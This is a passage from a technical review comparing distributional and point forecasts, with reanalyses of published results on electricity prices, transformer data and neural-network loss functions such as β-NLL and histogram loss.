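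On the VIX, the learned distribution produced a 24% loss. The index is usually moderate but occasionally jumps, and a single Gaussian cannot represent both its usual level and the rare spikes. Adding past errors to a point forecast would have avoided this loss.

### Electricity prices: one point forecast, two treatments of its errors

Electricity companies in Great Britain pay or receive the *imbalance price* for any difference between the power they contracted for and the power they supply or use. In *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting*, Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues (2026) forecast how far this price would be from the price set a day earlier. They tested their models on data from 2023, retraining them each month on all data since 2020.

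Two of the models use the same linear regression as their point forecast. One centers a Gaussian on this forecast, with a standard deviation calculated from the errors on the training data, and the other adds those errors directly to the forecast. The paper gives each model's improvement in pinball loss over a common benchmark. At 15.5 minutes before delivery, the improvement is 2.2% with the Gaussian and 17.1% with the past errors. Their losses are therefore 0.978 and 0.829 times the benchmark's, so using the past errors instead of the Gaussian reduces the loss by 15%. The reduction is 15% at 30 minutes and 12% at 60 minutes.

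Stylpnopoulos and colleagues attribute this difference to the Gaussian assumption, since the point forecasts are the same. The width of the Gaussian probably matters more than its shape. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, a Gaussian with the correct standard deviation scores only about 1% worse than the Laplace distribution. We would expect a loss of 12% to 15% if the Gaussian were about twice as wide as it should be, and this model's intervals were unusually wide. The training data include the energy crisis, when a few extreme prices could have greatly increased the standard deviation while barely changing most of the quantiles.

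The same study also tests more elaborate distributional models. One fits a separate regression for each of 19 quantiles. Another combines two Gaussians, one for when the grid has too much power and one for when it has too little, and predicts the mean and spread of each. The table shows how much lower their pinball losses are than those of the two converted forecasts.

| Minutes before delivery | Quantile regressions vs past errors | Two-Gaussian model vs past errors | Quantile regressions vs fixed Gaussian | Two-Gaussian model vs fixed Gaussian |
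|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 4% | 4% | 19% | 18% |
| 30 | 4% | 5% | 19% | 19% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 17% | 19% |

The gains are 17% to 19% over the Gaussian conversion, but 4% to 8% over the simple alternative of adding past errors. Part of the smaller gain comes from better central forecasts, because the medians of the two elaborate models had an MAE 2% to 4% lower.

### The same distribution scored twice

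Comparing a distribution's CRPS with the MAE of its own median removes any difference between forecasters. For a correct Gaussian forecast, the average CRPS is 0.71 times the MAE. Few papers report both averages for the same forecasts in the same unit.

*MercerFlow* (Kuleshov, Serov and Zaytsev, 2026) gives enough information to calculate the ratio for four datasets. For each forecast, the model, also called MercerFlow, uses a small neural network to turn random draws into 100 possible paths over the next 192 time steps. The paper gives the MAE of the median in the original unit but divides the CRPS by the average size of the outcomes.

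That average size is not reported, but it can be calculated from the point models' scores in the same tables. A point model gives the same number for every quantile, so its CRPS is its MAE divided by that average. On ETTh1, a dataset of measurements from an electricity transformer, the point model PatchTST has an MAE of 2.11 and a CRPS of 0.2302, which gives a divisor of 9.17. The other two point models give 9.18 and 9.19, so the divisor must be about 9.18. MercerFlow's CRPS of 0.188 is therefore 1.73 in the original unit, which is 0.77 times its median's MAE of 2.24.

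The table adds two earlier examples: Laio and Tamea's full distribution for river discharge and the fixed Gaussian that Walz and colleagues put around ECMWF's temperature forecasts.

| Forecast | MAE of the median | CRPS | Ratio | Ratio for a correct Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River discharge, 1 hour ahead (m³/s) | 10.2 | 7.7 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| River discharge, 6 hours ahead (m³/s) | 31.1 | 23.6 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
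| Temperature, 3 days ahead (K) | 0.998 | 0.748 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Temperature, 5 days ahead (K) | 1.543 | 1.153 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| MercerFlow, transformer data (ETTh1) | 2.24 | 1.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MercerFlow, transformer data (ETTh2) | 5.1 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| MercerFlow, weather data | 10.1 | 8.0 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| MercerFlow, electricity use | 174 | 137 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The last column is higher for MercerFlow because Kuleshov and colleagues compute the CRPS from nine deciles. If the distributions are roughly Gaussian, using all quantile levels would lower the four ratios to between 0.70 and 0.73. A fifth dataset, on road traffic, is missing because the paper rounds the point models' MAE too heavily to recover the divisor.

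The published gains over the median are thus 20% to 25%, and would be about 24% to 30% if every CRPS covered all quantile levels. Theory seems to be a good guide in these fields. Where the ratio is above the Gaussian value, the outcomes may have fatter tails or the stated spread may be wrong, but we can't tell which from the ratio alone. For the temperature forecasts, using the same spread on easy and hard days could explain the higher ratio. The invented example with standard deviations of 1 and 3 °C also gave a ratio of 0.75.

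A forecast can have a low ratio and still be inaccurate. On the electricity-use data, an older model called TSFlow has a ratio of 0.78, almost the same as MercerFlow's 0.79. But TSFlow's median is off by 320 on average, compared with 174 for MercerFlow.

The two scores must also be averages of the same kind. The imbalance-price study lists the *median* CRPS of its two-Gaussian model, which is 16.5 at the shortest lead time, and the *mean* absolute error of that model's forecasts, which is 31.0. Their ratio is 0.53, an apparent gain of 47%, but a few very bad forecasts raise a mean much more than a median. For a correct Gaussian, the median CRPS is 0.41 standard deviations, the mean CRPS is 0.56 and the mean absolute error is 0.80. Dividing the median CRPS by the mean absolute error would therefore give 0.51 even if the model had no special skill.

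### How much of the point models' deficit comes from the scoring?

Kuleshov and colleagues write that point models achieve good MAE on some datasets at the expense of "severe distributional degradation". These models produced only point forecasts, which the benchmark scored as point masses. To see how much this matters, we can compare MercerFlow's median with the best of the three point models on the same scale. All values are multiplied by 100, as in the paper.

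| Dataset | Best point model | MercerFlow's median | MercerFlow's distribution | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer data (ETTh1) | 23.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 18% |
| Transformer data (ETTh2) | 16.0 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 17% |
| Weather | 2.56 | 2.29 | 1.82 | 29% |
| Electricity use | 5.48 | 5.18 | 4.07 | 26% |

On both transformer datasets, the best point model has a better central forecast than MercerFlow, so the point model's entire deficit comes from being scored as a point mass. That scoring accounts for about four fifths of the deficit on electricity use and about two thirds on weather.

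In the paper's weather example, MercerFlow's lower CRPS comes mostly from its better central forecast, although the paper presents it as evidence of better distributional calibration. MercerFlow has a CRPS of 1.82, compared with 6.26 for DLinear, used here as a point model. The MAE is 10.1 for MercerFlow's median and 27.56 for DLinear. The better central forecast accounts for 89% of the difference in CRPS, and the spread accounts for the other 11%.

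Converting the point forecasts into distributions by adding past errors could change some rankings. On ETTh1, PatchTST's score would have to fall by 18% to match MercerFlow's. A correct Gaussian spread would lower it by 23% when the CRPS uses nine deciles. A real conversion might achieve less, especially if the size of the errors varies a lot, so the ranking remains uncertain until someone tries it. On the weather data, the required reduction is 29%, so MercerFlow would probably stay ahead.

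*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) avoids this problem by converting its two point models with conformal prediction before comparing them with models that output distributions. But the conversion reserves 364 days of forecasts for measuring errors, which leaves the point models with 1,085 days of training data, while most of the other models get 1,449. A small advantage for the distributional models in such a design could come from the extra data.

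### Typical gains, and why they should not be averaged together

The next table gives the ranges from the studies above. They come from only a few fields, so they are a rough guide.

| The distribution is compared with | Usual gain in CRPS | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Another forecaster's bare point forecast | 14% to 43% | Adding a spread, plus any difference in the central forecasts |
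| Its own median | 20% to 25% | Adding a spread |
| A point forecast converted with past errors | 1% to 8%, sometimes negative | A better shape, a spread that varies from case to case, and any difference in the central forecasts |

The range of gains over bare point forecasts has no real upper limit, because any distribution looks good against a poor enough point forecast. The range for converted forecasts assumes a sensible conversion, unlike the overly wide Gaussian in the imbalance-price study. The gain from ECMWF's ensemble is also near this range, with a CRPS 5% better than that of its converted single forecast for temperature three days ahead.

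An average over all three kinds of comparison would depend mostly on how many papers of each kind it included. Ranking studies by their gains across kinds would also be misleading. The radiation-belt study has a gain of 14% over a bare point forecast, while the mixtures in the stock-return study have a gain of only 3.7% over point outputs with past errors added. If adding past errors lowered a point forecast's score by 25% in both fields, as the fixed Gaussian did for temperature, the deterministic radiation-belt forecast would score 0.374, and the probabilistic version, at 0.429, would be 15% worse. The stock-return mixtures would have a gain of 28% over bare point forecasts.

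## Does forecasting a distribution also improve the median or the mean?

On two of the four MercerFlow datasets, the median of the predictive distribution had a lower MAE than the best point forecast, and on the other two it had a higher MAE. This is the strictest way to compare the two approaches because it scores a single number from each with the same error measure and gives the distribution no credit for its spread.

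### Nothing to gain with unlimited data

Suppose two forecasters have the same information about tomorrow's temperature, which implies the distribution from the first section: 18, 20 or 24 °C with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. One forecaster knows this distribution and calculates that its mean, 20.5 °C, has the lowest expected squared error. The other has never estimated a distribution but has an unlimited record of similar days. By trying different numbers on that record, the second forecaster also finds that 20.5 °C gives the lowest average squared error. If the penalty is absolute error instead, both arrive at the median of 20 °C.

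The true median has the lowest expected absolute error and the true mean has the lowest expected squared error, so knowing the rest of the distribution cannot lower either error further. Any gain from forecasting a distribution must come from limited data, easier training, or a point method that estimates the wrong quantity.

A wrong target is the easiest of these to fix. If a point method loses on MAE only because it was trained on squared error and the outcomes are skewed, as in the earlier log-normal example, its developers can train it on absolute error instead.

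### Giving noisy cases less weight

With limited data, a method that estimates the spread can learn the centre more efficiently. Training on squared error gives every past case equal weight, although an outcome from a volatile day provides less information about the centre than one from a calm day.

Neural networks that forecast a Gaussian usually output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each case. Developers train them by minimising the *negative log-likelihood*, which for an outcome y is, apart from a constant,

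log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The squared error is divided by σ², so when the network fits the mean, a case with a standard deviation of 3 gets one ninth the weight of a case with a standard deviation of 1.

To see how much this can help, suppose a forecaster has to estimate one common mean from n observations with a standard deviation of 1 and n with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the plain average is

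(n × 1 + n × 9) / (2n)² = 2.5/n.

With weights of 1 and 1/9, the variance is

1 / (n + n/9) = 0.9/n.

Weighting thus removes 64% of the expected squared error in the estimated mean. But new outcomes also vary around the true mean, and no forecast can remove that variance, which averages 5 if both kinds of case are equally common.

| Observations of each kind (n) | Squared error on new cases, plain average | Squared error on new cases, weighted average | Reduction |
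|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25 | 5.45 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 5.25 | 5.09 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 5.025 | 5.009 | 0.3% |

With n = 10, the MAE falls by 2.4%. Models with many parameters have fewer observations per parameter, so they can gain more from the same amount of data. A linear regression with 50 parameters and 500 cases of each kind is roughly comparable to the row for n = 10.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows both standard deviations and that one mean fits all cases. Weighting can increase the error if the model is too simple. Suppose the calm cases have a mean of 0 and the volatile ones a mean of 1, but the model can output only one number. With unlimited data, the plain average is 0.5 and has a squared error of 5.25. The weighted average is 0.1, close to the mean of the calm cases, and has a squared error of 5.41.

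*Beyond Static Uncertainty* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weighting argument to motivate a network whose predicted spread carries over from one period to the next. The paper compares it with four well-known point models, each given a Gaussian output and trained with the same kind of likelihood. The network had a lower normalised MAE than all four on all nine datasets, but because every model was forecasting a distribution, the result doesn't show what forecasting a distribution adds.

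### Gains on electricity prices

Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, tested this more directly by adding a learned spread to three existing point forecasters. TimeXer is a transformer, CrossLinear is a single-layer convolutional network, and GCGNet combines a graph network with a variational autoencoder. The data were electricity prices, which alternate between calm and volatile periods, from the Nord Pool and PJM markets and from Belgium, France and Germany. Cataldo then scored only the central forecasts.

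| Network | Squared error, original | Squared error, with spread | Change | Change in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | 0.312 | 0.304 | −2.6% | −1.7% |
| CrossLinear | 0.310 | 0.298 | −3.7% | −3.9% |
| GCGNet | 0.344 | 0.287 | −16.5% | −11.0% |

These are averages over the five markets. The version with a spread had lower error in 28 of 30 comparisons across both error measures and all the individual markets. Both exceptions were for TimeXer in Germany.

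Cataldo retuned the training settings only for the versions with a spread and kept the developers' settings for the originals. Retuning doesn't explain the improvement for TimeXer, because with the developers' settings, the version with a spread still had an average squared error 3.0% below the original's, slightly better than after retuning. Cataldo reports no such check for the other two networks.

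The gains for TimeXer and CrossLinear are about as large as the 3% in the worked example. GCGNet's gain is much larger, but 58% of the total reduction in its squared error comes from Germany, where the error fell from 0.577 to 0.411. The original GCGNet did unusually badly there, as the other two original models both scored about 0.45. It also had a worse average than TimeXer, although Cataldo notes that GCGNet's developers had found it could beat TimeXer under similar conditions. The baseline may have come from a poor training run.

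Every figure comes from a single run, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a different random starting point. The 30 comparisons are also not fully independent, because each forecast appears twice, once for each error measure.

### When learning the spread makes the mean worse

Down-weighting helps when a case is noisy, but the likelihood also down-weights cases whose errors are large because the network has not learned them yet.

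*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) demonstrates the problem with a sine wave of height 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the wave in 100,000 updates. The same kind of network trained on the likelihood still fitted it poorly after 10 million.

Early in training, the network fits one part of the wave and predicts a nearly flat line for the rest. Where the fit is good, the predicted variance shrinks towards the true noise variance of 0.0001. The flat line has a mean squared error of about 0.08, so the predicted variance there rises to 0.08. Each well-fitted case then has about 800 times the weight of a badly fitted one. Further training mostly refines the part that already fits well, and the large predicted variance elsewhere accounts for the bad fit as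 if it were unavoidable noise. Seitzer and colleagues call this "rich get richer".

Their remedy, *β-NLL*, multiplies each case's loss by σ to the power 2β and treats this factor as a constant when updating the network. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, while β = 1 gives every case the same weight when the network fits the mean, as squared error does. They generally recommend β = 0.5, which reduces the ratio of 800 in the sine example to about 28.

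They compared these losses on 12 standard regression datasets and two tasks of predicting how objects move. For each loss, the table gives the number of datasets on which it had the lowest RMSE or was statistically tied for lowest, and its RMSE on the two movement tasks.

| Training loss | Best or tied, out of 12 | Sliding object | Robot arm moving an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 5 | 0.0192 | 0.00163 |
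| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 7 | 0.0064 | 0.00096 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 9 | 0.0074 | 0.00102 |
| Squared error | 12 | 0.0068 | 0.00103 |

On the standard datasets, no method of learning the spread had a clearly better mean than plain squared error. For the robot arm, β-NLL with β = 0.5 had a 7% lower RMSE, much more than the variation between training runs. In the sliding-object task, the ordinary likelihood gave little weight to a group of difficult cases that were the most important ones, because they contained the physical interactions the model was supposed to learn.

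Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, used a stricter baseline. They removed the parts of each network that were used only to predict the spread and trained the rest on squared error. Networks trained with the ordinary likelihood tied for the lowest RMSE on only one of 11 standard datasets. On a yacht-hull resistance dataset, the likelihood-trained network had an RMSE of 0.657, compared with 0.023 for the network that predicted only the mean.

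Their own remedy trains the mean on squared error and prevents the spread from influencing any layers that the two outputs share. The network therefore learns the same mean as it would without a spread output, so adding one can neither harm nor improve the mean.

Cataldo suggests that both sets of findings can be right because electricity prices have a changing volatility that models can learn from, while the data in Stirn and colleagues' study did not. Stirn and colleagues' experiments count against this explanation. They added noise that varied across each image to a collection of handwritten digits, and the network trained with the ordinary likelihood still had an RMSE of 2.33, compared with 1.04 for the mean-only network.

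The choice of loss seems to explain more. Cataldo used β-NLL with β = 0.5 for the two networks with a Gaussian output. GCGNet had a Laplace output, whose likelihood divides the absolute error by the scale rather than the squared error by the variance. Both losses reduce the weight of hard cases less than the ordinary Gaussian likelihood does. Stirn and colleagues' data on a gene-silencing technique, where the measurement noise varies, are consistent with this. In all six versions of these data, the network trained with the ordinary likelihood had a slightly higher RMSE than the mean-only network. Training with β-NLL at β = 0.5 matched or beat the mean-only network in all six, by up to 3%.

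Learning the spread can therefore improve the mean forecast slightly if the noise varies and the loss does not give hard cases too little weight. In He and Zhang's stock-return study, described in the previous section, squared error did not differ significantly between point and distributional outputs.

### Easier training

Forecasting a distribution can also change how easily a network learns, even if the data contain no noise. In *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) trained networks to output a histogram, usually with 100 bins, and used its mean as the point forecast. During training, they replaced each outcome with a narrow Gaussian around it and penalised the networks for assigning probability to the wrong bins.

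In one test, the networks had to fit a rapidly oscillating sine wave. The histogram version learned much faster than the one trained on squared error. The data had no noise, so down-weighting noisy cases cannot explain this. Imani and colleagues attribute the advantage to steadier updates. With squared error, updates grow in proportion to the error, while the histogram loss keeps their size within tighter limits.

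On a dataset of medical scans, the histogram lowered the test MAE by 44%, from 0.176 to 0.098, but did not improve the RMSE. A network that used the same type of output layer with a squared-error loss reached an MAE of 0.105, so most of the improvement did not require learning a distribution.

Two results suggest that the advantage of predicting a distribution comes from the training process and not from the extra information in the distribution. Imani and colleagues tested the popular explanation that this harder task makes a network learn more useful internal features. They fixed the features at random values and trained only the last layer, and the histogram version still had a much lower MAE, 2.7 compared with 9.3. Adding the histogram as a second task to a network trained on squared error also brought little benefit.

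For time series, the effect depended on the type of network. The team forecast the oil temperature of electricity transformers 96 steps ahead on four datasets. The table shows the squared error for two of the datasets.

| Network | Hourly data, first transformer: squared-error loss | Hourly data, first transformer: histogram | 15-minute data, first transformer: squared-error loss | 15-minute data, first transformer: histogram |
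|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.071 | 0.383 | 0.034 | 0.324 |
| LSTM | 0.775 | 0.658 | 0.319 | 0.244 |
| GRU | 0.541 | 0.673 | 0.399 | 0.247 |
| Transformer | 0.533 | 0.639 | 0.243 | 0.259 |

The histogram mostly helped the LSTM and the GRU, two recurrent networks that are difficult to train. It made the linear model five to ten times worse on these two datasets. The linear model trained on squared error had the lowest error on all four datasets, so the models that the histogram improved were still less accurate than a simpler point forecaster.

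### Comparing an ensemble's mean with one member

If a distributional method outputs an ensemble of samples, the easiest point forecast to compare with the ensemble mean is a single member. A single member is a poor point forecast, as the earlier control-run example showed for absolute error, and the difference is even larger for squared error. If the distribution behind a calibrated ensemble has variance σ², the difference between a member and the outcome has variance 2σ², while the difference between the true mean and the outcome has variance σ². The mean of a large ensemble therefore has half the expected squared error of a single member.

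For the running example with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the expected squared error is 18 for one member, 9.9 for the mean of ten members and 9 for the mean of very many. This reduction does not show that a distributional method gives a more accurate central forecast than a point method. The appropriate comparison is with a point model trained on squared error, because that model is already trained to predict the mean.

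The same arithmetic affects training. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), which trains language models to predict numbers, notes that squared error on a single sampled answer pushes a model to give the same answer every time, but the CRPS does not generally do this.

### A diffusion model as a point forecaster

A *diffusion model* produces each sample by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a possible future remains. *SimDiff* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a diffusion model built specifically for point forecasting. It divides its samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of these averages. It repeats this with the samples reshuffled and averages the results. This procedure limits the influence of extreme samples.

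SimDiff had the lowest squared error on six of nine datasets. The headline 8.3% reduction is relative to other diffusion models, most of which forecast points less accurately than the best point models. Compared with the best point model on each dataset, SimDiff's squared error was about 1% to 6% lower on seven datasets, 3% higher on road traffic and 12% higher on Caiso, a California electricity grid dataset.

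Even the small gains may not come from modelling a distribution. SimDiff also has a new way of handling shifts in the level of a series between the past and the future. Without it, the squared error on the Nord Pool data rises from 0.534 to 0.555, which is worse than the 0.547 of the point model PatchTST. On exchange rates, the error rises from 0.015 to 0.019, which is also worse than PatchTST's 0.016.

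SimDiff's samples are also far too similar to be a calibrated distribution. On the electricity transformer dataset ETTh1, a single sample has a squared error of 0.408, and combining samples lowers it by only 3%, to 0.394. If the ensemble were calibrated, the reduction would be about 50%, and the variance of the samples would be close to 0.394. Ding and colleagues report a variance of 0.012, so the samples have less than a fifth of the standard deviation they should have. SimDiff therefore behaves much like a point forecaster with a little randomness, which averaging removes.

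### Why the forecast with the lowest squared error looks too smooth

A forecaster who issues the mean every day will predict extreme values less often than they occur. Suppose temperatures at some place vary around their long-term average with a variance of 25 °C², of which 9 °C² is predictable five days ahead and 16 °C² is not. Even a perfect five-day forecast of the mean then has a standard deviation of 3 °C across days, compared with 5 °C for the temperatures. If both are Gaussian, the temperature is more than 10 °C above average on 2.3% of days, but the forecast is that high on only 0.04%.

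Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) prove in *Expectations vs. Realities* that if any of the variation is unpredictable, no single-valued forecast can both minimise squared error and vary as much as the outcomes do. In the example, a forecaster can restore the missing variation in several ways, but each raises the error.

| Daily forecast | Standard deviation of the forecasts | Mean squared error |
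|---|---|---|
| Mean of the correct distribution | 3 °C | 16 |
| The same mean, with its distance from the average stretched by 5/3 | 5 °C | 20 |
| One random draw from the correct distribution | 5 °C | 32 |
| The temperature on a random past day | 5 °C | 50 |

Even when the forecast distribution is correct, no single value taken from it has both the lowest squared error and realistic variation. The mean minimises squared error but is smoother than the samples, which vary realistically. Switching to absolute error doesn't help, because the median, which minimises it, is just as smooth as the mean here. Evaluators can apply the CRPS to single-valued forecasts, contrary to what Green and colleagues write, but it then equals the absolute error and so favours the same smooth forecast.

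The team measured the trade-off on nine public datasets, using seven series from each and forecasting up to 200 steps ahead. They defined *realism* as the similarity between the distribution of all forecasts and that of all outcomes. When they accepted a squared error up to 5% above the lowest, realism improved by a median of 17.3%. They therefore recommend choosing the most realistic model among those nearly tied on squared error.

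In the same study, point models had the lowest squared error in about 79% of cases, and the means of probabilistic models did in about 20%. Single samples from probabilistic models never had the lowest squared error, but they were the most realistic forecast in about half of the cases. The count is biased toward point models because the main experiment included three types of them and only one type of probabilistic model.

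A forecast can be realistic in this sense and still be wrong on a particular day. In the table above, the temperature on a random past day is perfectly realistic, but its squared error is twice that of the long-term average.
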